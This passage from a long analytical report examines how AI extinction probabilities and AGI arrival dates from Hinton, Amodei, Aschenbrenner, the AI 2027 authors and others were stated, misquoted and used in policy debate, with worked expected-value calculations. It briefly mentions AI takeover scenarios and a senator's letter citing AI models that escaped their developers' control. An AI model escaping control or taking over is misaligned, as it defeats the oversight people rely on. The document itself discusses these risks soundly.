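| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none given |

None of the speakers said what governments or companies would have to do, or fail to do, for their figures to hold. Toby Ord at least defined the outcome he was estimating and gave a time frame of a century for his 1 in 10 estimate.

### Hinton, Musk and Bengio

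In March 2023 an interviewer asked Hinton to put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", and added only that it was "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*.

In June 2024, at a question-and-answer session with the AI evaluator METR, he said he thought the risk was more than 50 percent, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he put it at 10 to 20 percent. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that supports the case for alarm, quotes only the higher number.

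Hinton's 10 to 20 percent already allows for other people's views, so averaging it with their figures counts those views twice. If Hinton's own estimate were 50 percent and two colleagues each said 5, the mean would be 20 percent. If he then published 20 to allow for his colleagues' views, a newspaper that averaged the three published figures would get 10.

Reports of Hinton's forecasts give different time periods. When he repeated the range on BBC radio in December 2024, the Guardian reported it as the chance of extinction within three decades. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of a later session, reports that he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe within 20 years. At a constant yearly risk, 20 percent over 20 years is about 1.1 percent a year, and 10 percent over 30 years is about 0.35 percent.

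At a conference in March 2024, Musk said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Hinton that it was about 10 or 20 percent. In April 2025, Hinton told CBS that he was in the "unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking over (Nolan, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). Each man cited the other, so their agreement is poor evidence that they reached the number independently. In the same interview, Hinton called his estimate a "wild guess" and said nearly all experts could agree that the chance was more than 1 percent and less than 99.

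Bengio gave his figure of 20 percent to the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023. He is the only one of the four who broke his figure into steps, which critics can dispute in a way they can't dispute a wild guess. He started from a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a chance of more than 50 percent that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those multiply to more than 25 percent, so he must have allowed for something else to reach 20.

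### "Really, really badly"

Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent comes from a 2023 interview with a podcaster whom JLW Newsletter (2026) identifies as Logan Bartlett. The range included the risk of people misusing AI, for example in ways that lead to conflict. CryptoRank reported the remaining 75 to 90 percent as the chance of realising AI's benefits in full.

In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said, "I really hate that term", and then gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they would go "really, really well". Taken literally, these figures exclude any outcome in between, but he was probably drawing a rough contrast for an audience.

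It is unclear exactly which outcomes he meant, but they included more than extinction. If a dictatorship used AI to stay in power forever, that would be a very bad outcome, but most people would survive it. If extinction accounted for a third of a 25 percent chance of very bad outcomes, the chance of extinction would be about 8 percent, and if it accounted for a tenth, the chance would be 2.5 percent.

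News reports described the missing event differently. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* wrote of a "society-ending disaster", and Windows Central reported the remark both as a warning about job losses and as the chance of AI "dooming us all".

According to the summary published with the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei went back to 10 to 25 percent in June 2026, now for the collapse of civilisation, and argued that Anthropic lowers the risk more than it raises it. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture* gave the whole range in its text but called it "a 25% collapse bet" in its subtitle. In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei complained that people had cut his forecasts about jobs down to three-second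 clips. He said he had always added that he didn't know what would happen and was giving only an order of magnitude.

### Lists of p(doom) values

After several well-known people had given percentages, others began to rank them. The *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, sorts researchers and executives from most to least worried and includes familiar dangers for scale. Amodei appears just above one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which is a 17 percent risk with one bullet in six chambers. But the roulette figure is one player's chance of dying, while Amodei's is for a catastrophe he hasn't defined. PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon, which makes comparison "a bit difficult".

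The estimates of Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, show how much the choice of event matters. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported that range for an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. On the same day, the Independent's headline put his chance of "doom" at 50 percent. Both numbers were Christiano's, and a list with one column for p(doom) has to drop one of them. A few days earlier, he had published separate estimates, including roughly 20 percent for extinction and roughly 50 percent for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

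Some entries aren't estimates. One widely used online table gives Holden Karnofsky's p(doom) as 10 to 90 percent. In the 2022 post that the table relies on, he imagined transformative AI arriving very soon and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10 percent or above 90. He was describing how confident a reasonable person could be. The same table dates a figure from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, although it comes from an interview published in 2011.

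JLW Newsletter compares Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and Bengio's 20 percent with less than 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, and concludes that the three can't agree. Different definitions can't explain a gap that wide, so the disagreement is real, even though Axios noted that LeCun regards any figure as a wild guess. But the much smaller gap between Hinton's range and Amodei's 25 percent may exist only because they have different events in mind. When Axios reported Evan Hubinger's estimate in September 2026, it presented Hinton, Musk and Amodei as having held the same position for years.

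More careful compilers leave gaps where a source lacks the information they need. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* converts estimates into yearly risks so that readers can compare them with the standards for dams, but it does not convert the AI researchers' 10 percent estimate because their survey set no date.

### Hinton's number at the Capitol

In a statement on X in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted Hinton as seeing a "10% to 20% chance" of AI wiping out humanity. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) printed the full text, which gives no time period, conditions or basis for the figure. Sanders left out Hinton's own estimate of over 50 percent, even though it would have helped his case. He also left out that Hinton had called the range a wild guess, which would have weakened it.

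Sanders repeated the number on 29 April during a livestreamed panel at the Capitol (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026). When he asked the panellists whether people like Hinton were exaggerating, Max Tegmark replied that they were "sugar coating it", according to a transcript of the event, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. Citing one of his own papers, Tegmark put the chance of ending civilisation well above 20 percent if companies pursued completely unregulated AI. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, put the risk above 50 percent "if we don't do anything".

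Within a few minutes, the audience heard an unconditional figure for extinction, a figure for the end of civilisation without regulation, and a figure that assumed nobody would act. The last two don't contradict the first. Krueger also supplied part of what Sanders had left out, explaining that Hinton personally thought the risk was more like 50 percent but had lowered his figure to account for other experts' views. Krueger was less careful with surveys when he said that most AI experts see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only one version of the question produced even a narrow majority.

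Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Sanders had convened the panel himself. Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), an article written by AI software, instead describes it as a hearing of the Senate's health, education and labour committee, at which members questioned witnesses and a researcher "testified" about the 10 to 20 percent. Sanders is the committee's senior minority member, which may explain the mistake. The article also changes what the percentage refers to, from wiping out humanity to "catastrophic AI outcomes". A reader who found only this article could reasonably cite Hinton's guess as evidence given to the Senate.

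There is little reason to think the number led Sanders to his position. By April he was already backing a moratorium on new AI data centres, and he cited open letters and warnings that contained no percentages. In an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Sanders (2026) demanded a pause in AI development without giving any probability. He cited AI models that had escaped their developers' control, new viruses made with AI, and the companies' own promises to stop.

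### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on such figures at all. They say that a government that stops companies from releasing AI models anyone can download owes an explanation to the people this disadvantages, and that a probability the forecaster can't justify doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts privately.

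They see three ways to justify a probability. One is to use past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no reference class. People have tried using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely it is that anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

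A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate how large an asteroid would cause a global disaster. AI forecasters have tried something similar, basing their forecasts on the amount of computation in a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this approach far shakier, and point out that they concern when AGI might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

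The only remaining basis for a forecast is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found ordinary speculation about superintelligence rather than quantitative models.

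A forecaster with a good record on elections or wars may not be good at forecasting extinction. Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he has since admitted that this was too early by a factor of about three. That error is almost no evidence about whether his 10 to 20 percent estimate of extinction risk is right. Ordinary records are also a poor way to identify people who overestimate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. By their calculation, telling with 95 percent confidence which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

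These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule. If every question was about an event with a true chance below 1 percent, roughly a thousand would be enough. Scoring could therefore, in principle, identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks, but it wouldn't show that skill at forecasting rare storms or bank failures extends to AI.

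Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gave zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the top of their range. One way to score questions about the distant future is to pay participants for predicting each other's forecasts, which lets them profit from repeating the published median.

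### Numbers compared with words

A common reply is that refusing to state a probability only hides one. A minister who rejects a safety law because the danger is too speculative is assuming that the probability is below some level, and nobody can challenge that level if it isn't stated. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that some measures are worth taking for other reasons, so nobody needs the number. That is true of better computer security, but a long pause in AI development is hard to justify unless the risk is substantial.

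Verbal forecasts are also harder to interpret than they seem. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Hinton's "not inconceivable" is even vaguer, because it sounds like a remote chance but would also fit his own estimate of above 50 percent, which he gave 15 months later.

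Others say that changes in someone's p(doom) are informative even if its level is arbitrary. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20 percent to more than 80 in two years, which shows that he had become far more worried even if neither figure is reliable. But such comparisons only work if the question stays the same. Amodei said 10 to 25 percent, then 25, then 10 to 25 again, which looks as if his alarm rose and subsided, though each remark may have expressed the same opinion. And if 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, as Axios suggests, a researcher could learn a great deal and still say 10 percent.

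### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky also dislikes p(doom), although lists put his above 95 percent. In 2008 he advised against turning a vague impression into what looks like a probability, and wrote that "Numbers should come from numbers." He would now rather ask which policy would be enough to prevent extinction, or how likely doom is if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques. A plain p(doom) combines how dangerous someone thinks AI is with how they expect governments and companies to respond, and only the first helps a government decide what to do.

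Suppose one adviser thinks extinction is 90 percent likely without a treaty and 1 percent likely with one, and is 90 percent sure that governments will sign it. This adviser's p(doom) is

$$0.1 \times 90\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 9.9\%.$$

Another adviser thinks the risk is 10 percent whatever anyone does, and so considers the treaty worthless. The two advisers would appear side by side in a list, even though the first thinks the treaty is worth almost any sacrifice.

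A person's p(doom) can understate how high they think the underlying risk is. PauseAI's entry for its founder, Joep Meindertsma, says that the remaining 60 percent "consists largely of 'we can pause'", so his p(doom) estimate of 40 percent already assumes that his campaign has a good chance of succeeding. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has called himself optimistic about p(doom) while saying that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", according to Axios.

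Yudkowsky's alternatives have drawn objections too. Researchers will probably have better techniques by the time anyone builds superintelligence, so an answer that assumes today's techniques may overstate the danger. People would also quote the answer without that condition. "Enough to prevent extinction" could mean lowering the risk to 10 percent, 1 percent or zero. A set of conditional forecasts, one for each policy a government is considering, would avoid most of these problems but be much harder to fit into a headline.

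### When the exact percentage matters

Whether a government needs to choose between 5, 10 and 25 percent depends on the decision. Suppose a measure costs $C$ and removes a share $f$ of a risk $p$ of losing $L$. On average it saves $f \times p \times L$, so it is worth its cost if

$$p > \frac{C}{fL}.$$

If the loss is a thousand times the cost of the measure, and the measure removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1 percent.

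| Chance of the loss | Average saving for each dollar spent | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | no |
| 1% | $1 | break-even |
| 5% | $5 | yes |
| 10% | $10 | yes |
| 25% | $25 | yes |

For this measure, the important disagreement is over whether the risk is above or below 1 percent. Whether Hinton or Amodei is closer to the truth makes no difference, because any estimate of 5 percent or more leads to the same recommendation. In the persuasion tournament, the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent was below the threshold and the AI experts' 3 percent was above it.

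The exact figure matters more when a measure is expensive or weak. If the measure removed only a hundredth of the risk, or cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 10 percent, the lower end of both Hinton's and Amodei's ranges. The figure also matters when a government decides how much to spend, or whether to fund pandemic prevention instead.

If a government averages its advisers' probabilities, one adviser can decide the result. If nine advisers say 0.01 percent and one says 10 percent, the mean is just over 1 percent, which is enough for the measure to pass. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about who becomes a forecaster therefore applies even when nobody needs a precise number.

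The test also makes the large assumptions that a small chance of an enormous loss is equal to a guaranteed loss with the same expected value, and that $L$ is finite and in the same units as the cost. If someone counts extinction as infinitely bad, any measure with the slightest chance of preventing it passes, however wasteful. The test leaves out who pays, whether waiting for more evidence would be better, and any harm the measure does, such as delaying new medicines or handing the lead to a less careful developer.

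The probability and the loss also have to describe the same event, so Amodei's 25 percent can't be used in the formula with the value of human extinction. If the average outcome he had in mind was a tenth as bad as extinction, his figure would be equivalent to a 2.5 percent chance of extinction, which is above a 1 percent threshold but below a 10 percent one.

The hardest quantity to estimate may be $f$, the share of the risk that the measure removes. The percentages from Hinton, Musk, Bengio and Amodei contain no information about it. A licensing law might remove a tenth of the risk, which could put the threshold at 1 percent, or it might remove none and not be worth passing at any probability.

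## How 2027 became the date for AGI, 2024 to 2026

The best-known date for AGI, 2027, was published with a supporting calculation, unlike Hinton's and Amodei's percentages. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible".

### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

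Aschenbrenner's own summary of the argument appears in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the announcement of a talk. He compared GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, which came out four years later, to a smart high-school student. Over that time, the computation used in training grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about as much again. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the two together give

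$$10^{0.5} \times 10^{0.5} = 10 \text{ times per year}, \qquad 10^4 = 10{,}000 \text{ times in four years}.$$

He attributed the rest of the progress to "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model make better use of its abilities, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks by itself. If these trends continued, he expected another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and adding four years gives 2027.

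The date depends heavily on the growth rate. Leaving unhobbling aside, if computation and algorithms together added 0.7 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1, the same 10,000-fold increase would take until late 2028. At 0.5 a year, it would take until 2031.

The link between computation and ability is less well established than the trends in computation. Engineers can measure how much computation goes into a model, but nobody has a scale of ability on which the step from preschooler to high-school student is as large as the step from high-school student to AI researcher, so computation could grow exactly as Aschenbrenner expected without producing AGI in 2027.

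"Strikingly plausible" also isn't a probability, and could mean 20 percent or 60. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) kept the phrase, specified the event as models doing the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and warned that "none of this is set in stone". Six weeks later, Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) disputed the essay's assumptions but described Aschenbrenner as arguing that AGI "will arrive". This made the claim firmer than Aschenbrenner had, as a critic had also done with the claim about 47 percent of jobs.

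### Anthropic's date for the White House

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its advice on a national AI plan. The company wrote that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel laureates in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. It gave no probability for this forecast. It also asked the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply for AI by 2027, so the date was now part of a request for a particular policy.

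That same month, Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei as saying that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026". This is an earliest date, whereas Anthropic's submission gave an expected one. The quotation comes from an October 2024 essay, and in the same sentence Amodei added that human-level AI could also take much longer. Fortune reported that many researchers regarded such predictions as marketing, and that the predictions helped justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

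In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the House select committee on China that the company expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026.

### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, four weeks after Anthropic's submission. In its month-by-month scenario, AI systems take over all of the programming at a leading AI company at the start of 2027 and improve themselves into superintelligence by the end of that year.

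Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028 since he and his colleagues began the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024, and Lifland's was 2031. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explained that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, and "it would be annoying to change".

The scenario took considerable work to write, so the second reason is less flippant than it sounds. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote each period in order until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Moving the key event by a year would have meant changing everything that led up to it.

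A better defence is that a detailed story needs dates, and the most likely year is a natural choice. Lifland told AXRP that the group wanted to write a scenario that played events all the way through because it knew of no good ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and wanted to commit themselves to claims that people could later check.

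The title AI 2027 looks like a forecast, and people who knew only the title could not tell that Alexander, one of its authors, thought the year would probably pass without AGI. He suggested that readers treat the scenario as the 80th percentile for speed, which would leave about a one in five chance of events moving that fast or faster. In a passage quoted on Astral Codex Ten, he later put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 25 percent, defining AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

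For more than seven months, readers also had to look in the footnotes and supporting research to find the authors' longer medians. The authors added a paragraph about them to the foreword on 22 November 2025, "to prevent misunderstandings". Even people who engaged closely with the scenario had missed them. *My AI Predictions for 2027* called the scenario "way off", and its writer imagined gloating about it at Christmas 2027. One of the scenario's authors replied that this seemed to amount to saying that timelines were longer than 2027, and that "we actually all agree on that".

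By mid-2025, Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and *AI 2027* had all drawn attention to roughly the same year, but they weren't independent sources. Kokotajlo and colleagues open the foreword to *AI 2027* by citing predictions from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would arrive within five years. Kokotajlo had held a median forecast of 2027 since December 2022, so he can't have taken it from Aschenbrenner's essay, but the two had worked at OpenAI at the same time and could have influenced each other there.

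### Von der Leyen's "already next year"

JD Vance had read the scenario, but that doesn't commit a government to its date. The clearest example of a senior official presenting an imminent date as an institution's expectation comes from Brussels, where the predicted date was 2026.

In her budget speech of 20 May 2025, von der Leyen argued for more flexibility in the European Union's next long-term budget. The EU had allocated 90 percent of the current budget in advance, and the flexible part was worth less than 4 percent. As an example of how fast the world had changed since 2020, she said the expected date for AI to approach human reasoning had moved from 2050 to "already next year". She added that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

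Her argument didn't depend on the new date being right. If the 2050 forecast had been badly wrong, the forecast for 2026 could be wrong too, and that uncertainty is also a reason to keep money in reserve. She gave no source for 2050 either. It matches Cotra's 2020 median forecast, but there is no evidence that the Commission took it from Cotra. The dispute that followed was almost entirely about "next year".

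Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission supplied its quotations from Amodei, Huang and Altman in response to a freedom of information request from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group. In public remarks that Fortune had collected two months before the speech, Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, without giving a date, and Amodei gave 2026 as the earliest possibility. Such remarks give little support for an expected date. If the Commission relied on remarks like these, it turned the early end of a range into an expectation, as newspapers did with the IPCC's "12 years".

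On 10 November 2025, ICCL published the scientists' letter, which had 73 signatures at first and more than 200 within a week. The scientists wanted von der Leyen to retract her comment, examine companies' marketing claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. They also warned that unfounded claims were feeding a speculative bubble. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that they were also concerned that repeating executives' claims would damage the Commission's credibility as a regulator of the same companies.

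A spokesperson replied that the Commission was "not predicting human-level AI next year". It was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning meant preparing for several scenarios. Von der Leyen had said that AI would "approach" human reasoning, which does not have to mean reaching it.

Several accounts of the dispute dropped that distinction, much as she had dropped the conditions attached to the executives' remarks. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) summarised her claim as AI that would "reach human-level reasoning by next year". A columnist for TechCentral.ie wrote that she had said AI "will reach" human levels of reasoning in 2026, and dated the six-month-old speech to the previous week. Combs's headline mentions superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, which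 she hadn't mentioned in that sentence.

The defence is still only partly convincing. "Approach" has no agreed test, so the claim that AI will approach human reasoning is very hard to prove wrong. Naming a year made the claim informative, and "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction by any ordinary reading. The spokesperson defended a milder claim, that forecast timelines had become shorter, which was true and which von der Leyen could have made instead.

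The scientists had good reason to object to the evidence. A public body that presents a forecast as its own should have more to support it than quotations from three people who sell AI or the chips it runs on. But a financial interest is a reason to discount a forecast, and doesn't make it false. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, but only slightly. When these leaders predicted something within six months, someone who expected it to take six to 18 months would have done well.

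Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had some interest in finding that sceptics were wrong, though he reports that his own forecasts were too slow. His comparison covers only short-range progress, but it suggests that the Commission would have been less well informed about 2026 if it had ignored the executives and relied on more neutral forecasters.

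Shrishak and Birhane's list of the costs of hype includes the plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years and about €7 million over three years for the Commission's own generative AI tool. A government could want either one whether it expected AGI in 2026 or 2050.

### The "delay" of January 2026

AI progress in 2025 was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and the authors moved their dates later. In July Lifland took into account an experiment in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. By November Kokotajlo said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The group then released a new model on a website where visitors could change its assumptions.

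News reports in January made the change look much bigger by comparing the old mode of 2027 with model dates as late as 2034. The AI Futures Project explained that its website opened with Lifland's settings, and that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had all attributed the resulting dates to Kokotajlo. Lifland's median for automated coding was early 2032, whereas Kokotajlo's was late 2029. The website did state whose settings it used, but the group later made Kokotajlo's the default.

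In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Readers who compared 2027 with 2034 would have thought the group's forecast had moved later by seven years.

The authors had lengthened their timelines, as Kokotajlo himself had said, but the reports were wrong to treat this as the failure of a firm prediction. Kokotajlo's new median, the end of 2030, still left some chance of AGI in 2027.

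### Back toward 2027

Within weeks, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of their scenario's pace. The scenario put full automation of coding 21 months after publication and superintelligence 33 months after it. Dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which would move coding automation to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029.

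The figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping related ones first, gave an average of 75 percent and a median of 84. In July 2026 they added that new data pointed to about 75 percent even by their preferred method. At that pace, automated coding would arrive in August 2027 and superintelligence around the end of 2028. But these dates don't account for two changes they expected. Computation and staff numbers would grow more slowly, which would delay the dates, and AI would speed up research, which would bring them forward.

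In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their forecasts too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, reversing more than half of Kokotajlo's "delay" within three months.

The main evidence was METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, and now thought they doubled every 4. He had also thought automated coding would require a time horizon of three years of work at 80 percent reliability, but lowered this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

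A rough calculation shows how much these two changes matter. Suppose the best model had needed ten more doublings to reach three years. At 5.5 months each, that is 55 months. A target of one year is a third as long and saves $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ doublings, so the new wait is

$$(10 - 1.6) \times 4 \approx 34 \text{ months}.$$

That is 21 months sooner, and part of the change comes from a judgement about how capable a model has to be. Measurements of AI progress can't settle that judgement on their own.

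The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the dates only slightly. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They defined this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of happening before 2029. In November, the group also put the chance of AI outdoing top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

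Most of the change came from a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as it had been historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same result:

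$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7.$$

Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Measured by that speed-up, progress was five months ahead of the scenario, although benchmarks and other measurable quantities had been behind it. Both can be true because the scenario's later events depend mainly on how much AI accelerates AI research.

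The group estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
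| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall in 2027, but the methods behind them share much of their evidence. Several use figures from Anthropic or METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If 80 percent of that came from AI, AI's contribution, put at 1.7 times, could be as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.4. The February date rests on the few runs that had reached the 1.7-times speed-up, fewer than one in 25 under Kokotajlo's August assumptions. When the group also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though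 probably not ones that would change the main conclusion.

The update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which gives its writers a motive to make the danger sound close, much as company leaders have a motive to make their products sound powerful.

### Wrong quotations and nearly right dates

Lifland and colleagues chose the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It omits both the condition and any probability, and "after all" suggests that they had once predicted 2027 and then given it up. It has some of the same faults that the group had spent January correcting in journalists' work. Nine days later, Defense One's headline for *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) was more careful in one respect, stating that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

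In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the update, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. He also thought many forecasters were catching up on evidence they should have considered months before, which would be the slow updating that Cotra suspected in herself. He thought it was a mistake for a plan to depend on having more time than 2027 allows, or on something decisive happening that year.

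This is more useful to a government than deciding whether 2027 was right. Anyone who ignored the forecast's range of dates would have been badly prepared for November. That includes someone who read in January that experts had pushed back their date for AGI and concluded that 2027 had been discredited, and someone who had believed since 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive in 2027 and had made no plans for 2030.

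If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, people who quoted *AI 2027* as a firm prediction will have been close to right about the year, even though they misquoted its authors. The authors' confidence in November 2026 doesn't mean they were confident in April 2025, when most of them expected a later date and didn't have the evidence that changed their minds. The date hasn't been proved right yet, because the November update is itself a forecast.

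Even then, people may not agree on the outcome. The last of nine predictions for the following year in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, reads in full "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, although Benaich scores his predictions every year and strictly requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. To score "AGI 2027", he will have to choose a definition after he already knows what AI can do.

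## The 10 percent extinction figure reaches the public and Congress, September to December 2026

One Anthropic employee's estimate of the risk of human extinction became national news in the United States two months before the AI Futures Project moved its forecast back to 2027. Well-known AI researchers had been giving similar percentages for years and had drawn far less response.

### The posts of 8 September

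On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...".

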